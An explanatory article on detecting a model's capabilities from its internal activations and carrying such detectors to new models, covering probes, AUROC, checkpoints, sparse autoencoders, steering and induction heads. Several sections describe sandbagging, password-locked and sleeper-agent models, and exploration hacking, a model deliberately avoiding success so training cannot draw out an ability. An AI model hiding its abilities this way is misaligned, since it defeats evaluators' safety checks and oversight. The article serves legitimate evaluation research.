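# Detecting a capability by its internal signature and transferring the detector to new models

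## What an internal signature of a capability is, and what it would be for

A capability of an AI model is something the model can do when prompted or trained to do its best, even if it doesn't normally do it. An internal signature of a capability is a measurable pattern in the numbers the model computes, or in the numbers fixed by training, that is present when the capability is present and absent otherwise. A detector is any procedure that turns those numbers into a score for the signature. Researchers hope to build detectors on models with known capabilities and then use them on models whose capabilities nobody has established. So far, most experiments that transfer detectors between models have tested for other properties, such as whether a statement is true or a request is harmful, and success with those doesn't guarantee success with capabilities.

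Suppose a developer worries that a newly trained model can break into computer systems, and the model solves four of 50 test tasks of this kind. The model may lack the ability, or it may have the ability and the test failed to bring it out, because the prompts were clumsy, because later training taught the model to fumble such requests, or because it did badly on purpose. The developer would want quite different safeguards in the two cases, but can't tell from the score which one applies.

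### Why a low score settles little

A test like this counts successes. Leaving aside luck and leaked answers, a success shows that the model can do the task, but a failure shows only that it didn't do it on that occasion, with that prompt. The score is therefore a lower bound on ability. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che et al., 2025) makes the same point about harmful behaviour, noting that a model may be capable of worse than any set of test inputs reveals. More testing can raise the bound, but it can't show how far the model's ability exceeds it. This matters because, as *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) notes, safety cases, the arguments developers give for deploying a model, increasingly rest on tests showing that it cannot do something dangerous.

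Some of the reasons for a misleading failure are dull. The model's output varies from run to run, the question is ambiguous, or the script that reads the answers misreads one. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) calls a single failed item "an observation rather than a diagnosis" and counts as a capability only a stable pattern over groups of similar items. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) puts a like requirement into a formula. In simplified notation, a model has the capability if, over a large number $N$ of random trials,

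$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} m(q_i, p_i) \geq \tau$$

where $q_i$ is the question in trial $i$, drawn from a set of similar questions, $p_i$ is the prompt template, $m$ measures how well the model did, and $\tau$ is a baseline that the average must clearly beat, even after small changes of wording.

The formula's result depends heavily on the choice of prompts. For example, a model that answers correctly only when the prompt contains a password will perform near the baseline on average over ordinary prompts and far above it over prompts with the password, even though its weights are the same. *The Master Key Hypothesis* therefore distinguishes latent capabilities, which prompting or steering (adding a vector to the model's activations as it runs) can bring out, from absent ones, which the model would need training to acquire. The developer with the score of four out of 50 wants to know whether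 the capability is latent or absent.

Researchers build password-locked models to study sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below one's ability on a test. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes two standard set-ups, password locking and prompting an ordinary model to underperform. It also reports that fine-tuning, a short round of further training, recovers the hidden ability from a small number of correct demonstrations. *Reference-Grafting* overwrites selected activations without changing any weights, and matches fine-tuning on multiple-choice reasoning in eleven locked models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. These models therefore had the ability despite their low scores. It may be harder to recover an ability that a model hides for reasons of its own, and *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025)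 warns that password-locked models may be the easier case.

Elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's best performance, can thus go well beyond better prompts. *When can we trust model evaluations?* (Hubinger, 2023) explains what each form of elicitation has to assume. Prompting alone assumes that the model isn't gaming the test, since nothing penalises a wrong answer. Reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for success, assumes that the model will sometimes succeed. If the model deliberately avoids ever succeeding, which Hubinger calls exploration hacking, there is nothing to reward. Fine-tuning on correct examples of the same kind as the test questions prevents this. To defeat it, a model would have to manipulate its own training updates, which Hubinger thinks is so difficult that such tests should stay reliable until models are well beyond human level.

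This is a strong case for using fine-tuning instead of studying internals, but fine-tuning needs correct examples, and there are none for a task that no human can demonstrate. Its successes can also be ambiguous. If the score rises after a few demonstrations, the ability was probably latent, but if it rises after a great many, the training may have taught it. Reading the internals would require neither a correct answer from the model nor any change to its weights. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) identifies a common premise in this kind of safety work, that a model's internal representation may contain structure that is easier to read than to elicit through behaviour. That work is mostly about detecting truth and policy-relevant information, and the premise is still a conjecture for abilities.

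### Activations, directions and probes

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer and token position, it computes a vector called an activation, often several thousand numbers long. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer adds its output to a running sum, called the residual stream, which the next layer receives. An early layer's output stays available to later layers unless something cancels it, so the residual stream is a convenient place to look for a capability's signature.

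Think of an activation as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. If the points for French sentences lie mostly to one side and the points for English sentences to the other, then the line from one group to the other is a direction, and how far a point lies along it gives a guess at the language. A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that makes such guesses. Given an activation $h$, a linear probe computes

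$$s = w \cdot h + b$$

where the vector $w$ is the direction and $b$ is a constant. Training chooses $w$ and $b$ so that $s$ comes out high for examples with one label and low for examples with the other. The language model itself doesn't change.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces probes to 2016 work by Alain and Bengio, who used them as a diagnostic tool to study what information a linear classifier could recover at each layer. The paper also describes their later use as safety monitors that flag high-stakes conversations or deceptive intent. None of these uses measures what a model can do.

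A probe that predicts well has found information in the activations, but the model may not use that information, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) stresses in reviewing these methods. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore tests both whether each probe detects the property and whether adding its direction to the activations changes what the model does. Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, gives an example from image recognition of how a probe can mislead (Olah (2023), in *Interpretability Dreams*). Networks that recognise dogs contain a dog-head detector, but the layers just before it have separate detectors for snouts, fur and eyes. A linear probe on one of these earlier layers will combine those features, making it look as if the layer already has a dog detector.

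The usual measure of a detector's quality is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that the detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose the positives score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and the negatives 0.6 and 0.2. The positive scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Because the AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, a detector can keep a good AUROC on a new model and still misclassify every negative case. If the new model shifts every score up by 0.5, the AUROC stays at 0.83, but a cut-off of 0.5 now labels all five cases positive.

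### Where the idea came from

The idea of checking a model's abilities from the inside grew out of a larger ambition to list everything a model represents. Interpretability researchers call the items on such a list features. One tool for finding them is the sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations using a few features from a large learned dictionary. With a complete list, one could confirm that a dangerous feature was absent. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) calls this hope "enumerative safety" and credits it to Olah and to Nelson Elhage and colleagues. In the paper's example, researchers have identified every component of a network and found no mechanism relating to bioweapons, so they could predict that the model probably can't teach anyone to make one.

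Olah described the plan as vague and highly speculative. In *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Lewis Smith doubts the plan's underlying assumption, roughly that a network's workings break down completely into features. If they don't, going through a list of features and checking each one is not obviously a good strategy. A detector for one capability needs only a single pattern rather than a complete list. However, a negative result means only that the detector didn't find this pattern, which is far from proof that the capability is absent.

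*Interpretability Dreams* also bears on whether detectors can transfer to new models. Olah observes that many features recur across separately trained vision models, and he expects this "universality" to hold to some extent in general. Each feature researchers identify would then give them a "stable foothold" in models that don't exist yet. His evidence came largely from image networks and from features such as edge detectors, which are much simpler than the ability to exploit a software flaw.

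Also in 2023, Hubinger proposed understanding-based evaluations, which would judge a developer on how well it understands its model as well as on how the model behaves. He wanted them to test alignment, meaning what a model would try to do, rather than capability, because he thought fine-tuning was an adequate way to test what a model is able to do. He acknowledged that little of this existed yet, and where his essay lists the key assumption behind each kind of test, the entry for understanding-based evaluations is three question marks.

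Sharkey and colleagues list as an open problem predicting which abilities a model appears to lack but would show with good enough prompting or fine-tuning. They cite evidence that fine-tuning can mask an ability that the base model (the pretrained network before fine-tuning) had, and that simple changes undo the masking. They also cite a finding that fine-tuning improves performance mainly by strengthening circuits the model already has. Both results suggest that there is a recognisable signature to find before the behaviour appears. However, they also note that capabilities often unfold over many steps, whereas current interpretability work mostly explains a single prediction. Breaking into a computer system, for example, takes a long run of actions, and no single activation need contain the whole capability.

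The boldest version comes from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), he describes as a "long-run aspiration" something like a brain scan for AI models, a checkup that would reveal tendencies to deceive, weaknesses to jailbreaks, and the "cognitive strengths and weaknesses of the model as a whole". He would bet strongly that interpretability will allow reliable diagnosis within five to ten years, and he gave Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027. These are a company leader's hopes and targets, and the essay offers no detector of a capability. Doctors can interpret a medical scan because scans have been compared across a great many patients whose condition was established by other means.

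### Four things a detector might read

If a detector gives a high score when the developer's model reads a request to exploit a flaw in a web server, it may be responding to the topic of computer security. Many published safety probes similarly detect properties of the text. For example, *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) trained small classifiers on the final-layer activations of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, to recognise harmful content. They reached F1 scores (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) of 99%, 83% and 84% on three benchmarks. This is useful for filtering, but it doesn't show whether Llama could carry out the harmful requests, and the paper didn't test the classifiers on a second model.

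The detector may instead be responding to what the task requires. A question about the history of a security flaw and a request for working attack code share a topic, but only the second requires the ability to write an attack. A model could distinguish the two requests without being able to write the code, just as a person who doesn't know Hungarian can tell that a letter needs a Hungarian speaker.

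What the developer wants is a sign that the model possesses the ability. This is different again from a sign that the model is using it at the moment. Use implies possession, so a reliable detector of use would be valuable whenever it fired. Its silence would mean little, because a model that is sandbagging may never start the computation. (It may also work out the right answer and then withhold it, in which case a detector of use would catch it. Which of these happens presumably depends on how the sandbagging came about.)

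Ability also has to be distinguished from inclination. Hubinger does this by asking whether a model could do a task if it were trying to and, separately, under what circumstances it would try. This distinction depends heavily on what "trying" means. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, object that capabilities are measured without anyone having examined what it means to say that a model is able to do something. Still, the distinction is clear enough to sort most detectors. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) on "sleeper agents", models with a hidden policy that a trigger switches on, such as a prompt placing the conversation in 2024 instead of 2023. A linear probe detected the hidden behaviour even though the examples used to fit it contained neither the trigger nor the harmful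 behaviour. The examples could be as unrelated as an exchange about whether the model is doing something dangerous. This result concerns inclination, since the sleeper agent has the same abilities with or without the trigger.

A probe scores one input at a time, but the developer is asking about the model as a whole. In an ordinary probing experiment, every example comes from the same model, so positive and negative examples differ only in their text. If the model has the ability, it has it in every example, so the probe can't learn the difference between having the ability and lacking it. It will instead learn to detect the text's topic or its demand for the ability. An experimenter can get some variation from a single model by comparing tasks it solves with tasks it fails, but those tasks also differ in difficulty. Learning what distinguishes models with the ability from models without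 it requires several of each, because even ten thousand prompts run through one model provide only one example of a model.

### The procedure in five steps

However the details vary, building a detector on known models and using it on an unknown one comes down to the same sequence.

1. Choose the known cases. Ideally these are models that have the ability and otherwise similar models that lack it. Two versions of one model, from before and after it learned the skill, come close. The models on which researchers build the detector are the source models.
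2. Label them. Someone has to establish which cases have the ability, and the main way to do that is elicitation. The labels therefore inherit the weakness that the detector is supposed to remedy, because a source model marked as lacking the ability may only have failed to show it. Model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have, lack or hide a known property, ease the difficulty, since their makers know a good deal about what they put in.
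3. Fit the detector on some of the cases and test it on others. A text-only baseline, a classifier that sees the words of the input and nothing of the model's internals, belongs in this step. If it does as well as the probe, the probe may be reading no more than the words.
4. Carry the detector over to the target model. If source and target come from the same base model, the old direction may still point at roughly the same thing. Two models trained separately have no such common coordinates: the 700th number in one model's activations has no particular relation to the 700th in the other's, and the vectors may not even have the same length. The detector then needs a translation between the two spaces, or a signature that doesn't depend on coordinates.
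5. Decide. The developer sets a cut-off and settles beforehand what a score on either side of it will lead to. A high score next to a poor test result is a reason to spend more on elicitation, which can confirm the ability by producing it. A low score is harder to act on, because the target model may lack the ability or may have it in a form that none of the source models had.

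## Fitting a detector on a model whose abilities are known

Researchers can get labelled cases for a detector from tasks a model solves and tasks it fails, from saved versions of a model (checkpoints) from before and after it learned a skill, or from models they have deliberately altered. In practice, something besides the ability always differs between the positive and negative cases, and the fitting procedure will use whatever separates them best.

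### Tasks the model solves and tasks it fails

The easiest way to get labels is to run one model on many tasks and record which ones it solves. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, ran Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 444 programming problems, and its first attempt passed the tests on 178 of them. Di Cicco took the activation at the last token of each prompt, before the model had written any code, and trained a linear probe on it to predict whether the attempt would pass. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.88 on problems it hadn't seen.

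Prompt length alone gave an AUROC of 0.66, so part of the probe's score might have come from length. To check, Di Cicco used a straight-line fit to predict each of the activation's 2,560 numbers from prompt length, then subtracted the predictions. A probe trained on the remainder still reached 0.84. This controls for length but not for difficulty, which also varied between problems.

*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) distinguished what is hard for people from what is hard for the model. The study used about 4,000 problems from the AMC, a mathematics competition for secondary-school students. Each problem had a difficulty rating based on the students' results and a success rate for the model under study. Linear probes predicted the students' difficulty with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87, where 1 means the same ordering and 0 no relation, but the correlations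 for the model's success rate were only 0.40 to 0.64. A probe trained on solved and failed tasks can therefore use a strong signal about how hard people find a problem. It doesn't use that signal alone, since the probes for model success predicted the model's failures better than the students' ratings did.

The same study found that success became harder to predict as the model reasoned for longer. With GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, increasing the reasoning effort from low to high raised accuracy on mathematics from 86.6% to 92.0%, while the probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A small nonlinear network still reached an AUROC of 0.76 from the same activations at high effort, so they contained some information that a single direction misses. Other information was presumably absent, because an activation taken before the model starts reasoning can't contain what the model will work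 out later.

A question's topic can cause a similar problem. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts (2025)* points out that language models are bad at questions whose answers change with time, such as how old Barack Obama is. A detector can learn to predict failure on all such questions without any information about what the model knows. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) fitted a direction on trivia that also predicted success on other factual datasets in three model families, which is some evidence that a direction can generalize beyond one set of questions. However, Lugoloobi and colleagues report that the approach reached an AUROC of only about 0.6 to 0.7 on grade-school mathematics. The trivia direction also correlated with the models' tendency to answer "I don't know", so it may measure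 confidence in recalling a fact more than any wider ability.

A better design would pair each solved task with a failed one of the same topic, length and difficulty for humans. It would still depend on the failures reflecting a lack of ability. Di Cicco gave the model up to four more attempts at each failed problem, along with the error messages, and it solved only 20 of the 266, so bad luck probably explains few of the failures. But each attempt was limited to 1,024 tokens, and the model may have failed some problems only because it reached that limit.

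### Checkpoints from before and after

Checkpoints come closer to the comparison a developer wants, because one version of the model has the skill and the other lacks it. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) followed subject–verb agreement, the ability to prefer "the keys are" to "the keys is", through the training of three open models with about a billion parameters each. Pythia-1B was about 50% accurate, close to chance, after 128 million tokens of training text, and above 90% after 4 billion. Both versions come from one training run, so they have the same architecture, tokenizer and kind of training data.

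The model also learned a great deal of other English over the same period, so a direction that separates early activations from late ones will mostly measure how much training the model has had. A large internal change also doesn't always come with a new skill. In OLMo-1B, accuracy mostly levelled off after 33 billion tokens, but the activations kept changing up to 3 trillion.

Testing parts of the skill that the model learned at different times can help narrow down the candidate signatures. Pythia-1B seems to have learned agreement with irregular plurals after about 1 billion tokens, and agreement across an intervening clause closer to 4 billion. If a pattern appears at 1 billion tokens and then changes little, it can't be the signature of the harder skill. There's no reason to expect a general measure of training to match the timing of either skill.

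### Models altered on purpose

With a model organism, researchers can add the ability by training the model on demonstrations, remove it by training the model to forget, or lock it. Demonstrations of hacking also teach the model their format and the vocabulary of hacking, so a detector that compares the trained model with the original may pick up either of these instead of the ability. A fairer comparison would use another copy of the original, trained for the same amount on the same topic but without any working attacks.

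In *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026) built 48 locked models from three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Each locked model answered school science questions well in one condition, such as when the prompt contained a password, and badly in the other. The researchers averaged the activations over 40 questions in each condition and used the difference between the two averages as a direction. Since the model has the ability in both conditions, this direction can only mark whether the ability is locked, not whether the model has it.

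According to Tan and colleagues, the early layers write onto this direction whether to underperform, a later layer reads it and selects an answer, and the rest of the activation holds the knowledge needed for the right answer. They tested this by replacing the activation's coordinate along the direction with its average honest value, at a single layer. In 28 of 33 runs with locks made by prompting, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, this restored the ability, with a median recovery of 96% of the lost accuracy. So the direction could help an auditor detect that a model is holding back, but in a model with no lock it would not show whether the model can answer science questions.

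The method failed at every layer on models locked by circuit breaking, a kind of retraining that pushes activations away from their original values. This lock changed the whole activation across a range of layers. The researchers restored the ability by giving the attention layers the data stored for the password, so the ability was still intact. A detector trained to tell such a model from the original would find differences almost everywhere, few of them related to science questions.

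Another difficulty is the small supply of suitable models. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* used ten model organisms. Two of them sandbagged, and both were made from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The paper acknowledges that ten is too few to estimate how often a detection method would succeed, though it is a respectable number for this kind of experiment.

### From labelled activations to a direction

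Whatever the source of the cases, the simplest detector needs only two averages. Let $\mu_1$ be the mean activation of the positive cases and $\mu_0$ that of the negative ones. The mean difference is

$$d = \mu_1 - \mu_0$$

and the score of a new activation $h$ is $d \cdot h$. This ignores how widely the cases scatter around their own averages. The Fisher discriminant takes the scatter into account:

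$$w = S^{-1} d$$

Here $S$ is the within-class covariance matrix, which measures how much the activations vary within each class and which dimensions vary together. Multiplying by its inverse gives less weight to dimensions in which cases of the same class differ widely.

Suppose that activations have only two dimensions, the negatives centre on $(0,0)$ and the positives on $(2,2)$. Within each class the variance is 1 in the first dimension and 4 in the second, and the two dimensions vary independently, so $S = \mathrm{diag}(1,4)$. The mean difference is $(2,2)$ and treats the dimensions alike. The discriminant is $(2/1,\ 2/4) = (2,\ 0.5)$, which relies mainly on the first and less noisy one. If both classes follow a normal distribution, the AUROC of any direction $w$ is

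$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{w \cdot d}{\sqrt{2\, w^{\top} S\, w}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For the mean difference the fraction is $8/\sqrt{40} \approx 1.26$, which gives 0.90. For the discriminant it is $5/\sqrt{10} \approx 1.58$, which gives 0.94. No other direction does better in this example.

In a real model, $S$ has thousands of rows and columns, and researchers usually have fewer examples than that. The matrix then has no inverse. The usual repair is to add a constant $c$ to its diagonal:

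$$w = (S + cI)^{-1} d$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. When $S$ does have an inverse, a very small $c$ gives the Fisher discriminant. A very large $c$ swamps $S$ and gives the mean difference, up to a scale factor that doesn't affect the AUROC. Values in between give a compromise. With $c = 2.5$ the example's direction is about $(0.57,\ 0.31)$ and its AUROC is 0.93.

Whether a given $c$ is large depends on the size of a model's activations, which varies widely between models. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) therefore measures $c$ in units of $\tau$, the average variance per dimension within a class. In the example, $\tau$ is 2.5. In the layers the paper studied, $\tau$ was about 0.01 for a Llama model and several thousand for a Gemma model.

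### Learned features as an alternative

A sparse autoencoder finds its features without using any labels. It computes the feature values $f$ from an activation $h$ and then tries to rebuild the activation from them:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}} h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}} f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training penalises both the error in the rebuilt activation $\hat h$ and the use of many features at once. Each feature has its own direction, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$. To make a detector, researchers look for a feature that is active in the positive cases and inactive in the negative ones.

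The dictionary is built without labels, so quirks in the labelled cases can't affect its features. They can still cause the wrong feature to be chosen, and with thousands to choose from, some will match the labels by chance. The dictionary may also lack a feature specific to that ability.

Features from two separately trained autoencoders don't correspond to one another, which makes it hard to compare checkpoints. Bayazit and colleagues instead used crosscoders, which learn a single list of features for several checkpoints at once. Theirs had 16,384 features, most of them unrelated to verbs. To find the relevant ones, the researchers estimated how much setting each feature to zero would reduce the model's preference for the correct verb. They did this at each checkpoint, then calculated each checkpoint's share of the feature's total effect.

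In Pythia-1B, one feature responds to plural nouns for people, such as "students". Of its total effect across three checkpoints, 2% occurred at 1 billion training tokens, 68% at 4 billion and 30% at 286 billion. For another feature, which responds to the word ending "-ists", the shares were 45%, 41% and 14%. Accuracy was stable between the last two checkpoints, so the model kept the ability while relying less on the "-ists" feature. A detector built on that feature at 4 billion tokens might have wrongly reported that the ability was fading.

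### Reading a property and changing behaviour

Researchers test whether a model uses the information a probe reads by changing the model's activations while it runs. They can steer the model along the probe's direction, ablate the direction by removing the activation's component along it, or patch that component by replacing it with a value from another run. If the direction matters for the ability, performance should change.

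Sadeghi and Becker found that the probe's own direction is usually the wrong choice for these tests. They studied truthfulness and sentiment, which are properties of a text and not abilities, in three models from different families. For each, they computed 13 directions with different values of $c$, plus the mean difference itself, and measured how well each direction detected the property and how strongly it steered the model. A larger push has larger effects of every kind, so they compared the directions at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount.

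Reading worked best near $c = \tau$, where AUROCs were 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 at the mean difference. Steering worked best at $10\tau$ and above. The researchers repeated the comparison at ten depths in each model, for a total of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. In 59 of them, the best range for steering was closer to the mean difference than the best range for reading, although the two ranges overlapped in four of these.

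The size of the gap is less certain. For truthfulness, the direction at $c = \tau$ moved the models' preference for true answers 21% to 64% as far as the mean difference did. For sentiment, the range was 76% to 100%, but it fell to 22% to 54% when the researchers used the same texts for reading and steering.

The two-dimensional example shows how this can happen. The discriminant $(2,\ 0.5)$ favours the first dimension because it is less noisy, but positives and negatives differ equally in both. Pushing a negative case from $(0,0)$ along the discriminant takes it to $(2,\ 0.5)$, well short of the typical positive in the second dimension. If later layers use both dimensions, the push has only part of the intended effect. The cosine between the discriminant and the mean difference (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) is 0.86 in the example. Real directions diverge much further,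 and Sadeghi and Becker report cosines of 0.25 to 0.46 at the end of their range that reads best.

So when a probe's direction barely steers the model, that is only weak evidence that the model ignores the property, because a direction computed from the same cases with a larger $c$ might steer it well. Steering successfully with the mean difference suggests that something along that direction matters, but it doesn't show that the probe's scores are right.

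Ablation has the same weakness. After the discriminant direction is removed from the example, a new probe trained on what remains still reaches an AUROC of 0.70. Removing the mean difference instead makes the class averages coincide, and the new probe performs at chance (0.5). A model could therefore behave much as before after losing the direction that best detects its ability.

Whether an edit works also depends on the layer. According to Tan and colleagues, it works only after the last layer that writes to the direction and before the first layer that uses it to determine the answer. If the edit comes too early, later layers write the old value back, and if it comes too late, the answer has already moved elsewhere in the activation. Failure at one layer is therefore weak evidence that the edit would fail at others.

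Positive results need controls as well. Almost any large enough disturbance lowers a model's score, so researchers compare the ablation with the removal of random directions. They should also test the ablated model on unrelated tasks, because a model that can no longer write valid code will fail at hacking too. Steering the model to raise its score is more convincing when it works, since steering in a random direction rarely makes a model solve problems it had been failing. But steering can only bring out an ability the model already has, so a failure doesn't count against the detector if the model lacks the ability.

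### Tree structure and success at finding paths

Dawes, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *H-Probes*, applied these methods to a task that a model clearly passes or fails. They gave models small binary trees, in which each node above the bottom row has two nodes below it, and asked for the shortest path from one node to another, sometimes through a third. The trees had three or seven nodes labeled with shuffled numbers, so a model couldn't rely on remembered answers. The study used 1,000 problems and six models, of which three were reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and three were older Qwen chat models.

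The researchers recorded the activations at the node labels in each final answer and reduced them to their ten main components of variation. They then fitted two probes on half of the examples and tested them on the other half. The first probe was fitted to find a small subspace in which the straight-line distance between two activations matched the number of steps between their nodes, and the second to find a direction that gave a node's depth below the root.

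| Model | Paths exactly right | Squared error of distance probe | Correlation of depth probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, 1.5B | 22.7% | 1.23 | 0.39 |
| Reasoning, 7B | 70.5% | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Reasoning, 14B | 88.5% | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Chat, 1.8B | 2.5% | 1.30 | 0.21 |
| Chat, 7B | 7.1% | 1.34 | 0.30 |
| Chat, 14B | 17.9% | 1.25 | 0.34 |

The distance probe worked much better in the two models that solved most of the problems. Within a model, it was also more accurate on paths the model got exactly right. The depth probe showed no such pattern among the reasoning models, and its correlation was lowest in the one that did best at the task.

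A simpler explanation could account for part of this. On a correct path that doesn't double back, two nodes that are three places apart in the answer are also three steps apart in the tree. A probe could therefore do well by reading positions in the answer, and it would do worse on wrong paths, where those positions no longer match distances in the tree. Dawes and colleagues compared their probes with ones scored against shuffled tree nodes, which doesn't rule this out. They do show paths that double back and still produce a recognisable tree in the activations, but they chose those examples for their quality.

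For the causal test, they took problems that the largest reasoning model had originally solved and removed the six dimensions that the two probes had found at layer 31. Accuracy fell about as much as when they removed the six main components of variation in the model's reasoning text. This is a demanding comparison, since those components carry a lot of information. However, the probes were limited to the ten main components at the node labels, so their six dimensions were bound to be important. Removing six random dimensions from those ten would show whether the tree structure matters.

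The results on other tasks are mixed. On grade-school mathematics, where another language model had to infer the dependencies between solution steps, removing the distance subspace lowered the 14B reasoning model's accuracy on problems it had solved by 5.5 percentage points, compared with 2.7 for a random subspace. For the 14B chat model, the drops were 34 and 6 points. On a test of finding two nodes' common ancestor, only 52% of right answers stayed right after removing the probes' dimensions, compared with 73% after removing random ones. But removing the probes' dimensions also turned more wrong answers into right ones, and overall accuracy stayed at 40%.

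The distance probe's error is a candidate signature of an ability because it varies between models in roughly the right way. But the researchers studied only six models, and the better ones had also had a different kind of training. They also fitted a new probe for each model, which required the correct tree distances and answers from that model. They therefore measured how well a probe could be fitted, and did not test whether a finished detector would work on a new model.

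### An ability that sampled answers miss

*Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) studied whether Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a model with 64 layers, can tell that someone has tampered with its activations. The researchers made steering vectors for nine concepts, such as bread, death and programming. They added one of these vectors in layers 21 to 42 while the model processed an opening exchange with fixed wording. They then removed the vector and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. The text was the same with and without the injection, so the only trace was in the data that the attention layers had stored from the opening exchange.

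When the researchers simply asked the model, the probability of "yes" was 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% without one. Anyone sampling answers would have concluded that the model couldn't tell the difference. The researchers then used the logit lens, which applies the model's output step to an earlier layer's activations to show what word the model would produce if it stopped there. The runs with and without an injection began to differ at about layer 48. The gap was largest around layers 58 to 62, where the probability of "yes" approached 100% after an injection. The last two or three layers removed most of that gap.

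Better prompting brought out some of this ability. When the prompt included a document explaining how a model might have access to its earlier states, the probability of "yes" rose to 39.9% after an injection and only to 0.8% without one. A developer who had found an internal sign of an ability would hope for this kind of confirmation. But the right prompt differed between models. The same document lowered the accuracy of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model from 75% to 38%.

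The signal also contained information about which concept the researchers had injected. When the model was asked to choose from a numbered list, its middle and late layers pointed to "programming" almost every time, but never to cats or bread. With the best prompt, the choices carried 1.66 of a possible 3.17 bits of information about the concept. Injecting random noise instead of a concept vector had almost no effect on the "yes" answers, and injections on plain factual questions also had almost none. On factual questions the model often gets wrong, injections shifted the answer by up to 26 percentage points, so the model's uncertainty may explain part of the effect.

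Researchers disagree about what ability this is. Lederman and Mahowald argue that readings like these show only that an injection's effects persist, not that the model recognises them. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit and claim only that the model can report the intervention. They did not test the signal causally. In a different model, Gemma3-27B, Macar and colleagues found that removing the directions associated with refusing requests raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. This is consistent with late layers suppressing the answer, but nobody has shown that the same mechanism operates in Qwen.

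The logit lens needs no fitting, so confusion in labelled cases can't affect it. It worked here because the researchers could test the ability with a question that has a one-word answer, which isn't possible for writing an exploit.

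## Signatures defined by what a mechanism does

A direction fitted on one model is only meaningful in that model's activation space. Researchers can avoid this limit by defining a signature as something a part of the network does on a chosen test. They can then run the same test on any model with the right kind of parts.

### Induction heads

Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens. At each token, a head spreads a total weight of 1 over that token and the ones before it, then copies information from them in proportion to the weights. An induction head uses this to continue repeated text. Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it attends from the second "cat" to the first "sat" and makes "sat" more likely as the next word.

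*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines induction heads by two properties and tests for them on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token (prefix matching), and its output must make the model more likely to predict that attended token next (copying). Because the tokens are random, knowing which words usually go together doesn't help predict the next one.

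Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, give a formula for prefix matching. They take 50 random tokens and repeat them in the same order, which fills 100 positions. A head's score is then

$$S = \frac{1}{50}\sum_{i=1}^{50} w_{50+i,\;i+1}$$

where $w_{p,\,q}$ is the share of its attention that the head gives to position $q$ while the model is reading position $p$. They average the score over 1,000 random sequences.

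Here is the calculation for a sequence of only three tokens, "pond nail ruby pond nail ruby".

1. At the second "pond", the right place to look is the first "nail", because it followed the first "pond". Suppose the head gives it a weight of 0.9.
2. At the second "nail", the right place is the first "ruby". Suppose the weight is 0.8.
3. At the second "ruby", the right place is the second "pond", which followed the first "ruby". Suppose the weight is 0.7.
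4. The score is the average of the three weights, 0.8.

A head that spreads its attention evenly would score about 0.21 on this sequence and about 0.014 on one with 50 repeated tokens, so the longer sequence clearly separates induction heads from other heads.

The score depends only on where a head attends, so heads that find the place by different methods would pass the same test. Olsson and colleagues found that in small models, an earlier head stores information at each token about the one before it, and the induction head attends to tokens whose stored information matches the current token. In GPT-2 they saw evidence of another method, based on the tokens' positions.

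The researchers saved snapshots of 34 transformers during training. In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed abruptly in an early window, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training text. In the same window, the models became much better at using context, measured by the gap between how well a model predicts the 500th token of a text and how well it predicts the 50th. The gap grew from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4. At 0.4 nats, a model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50.

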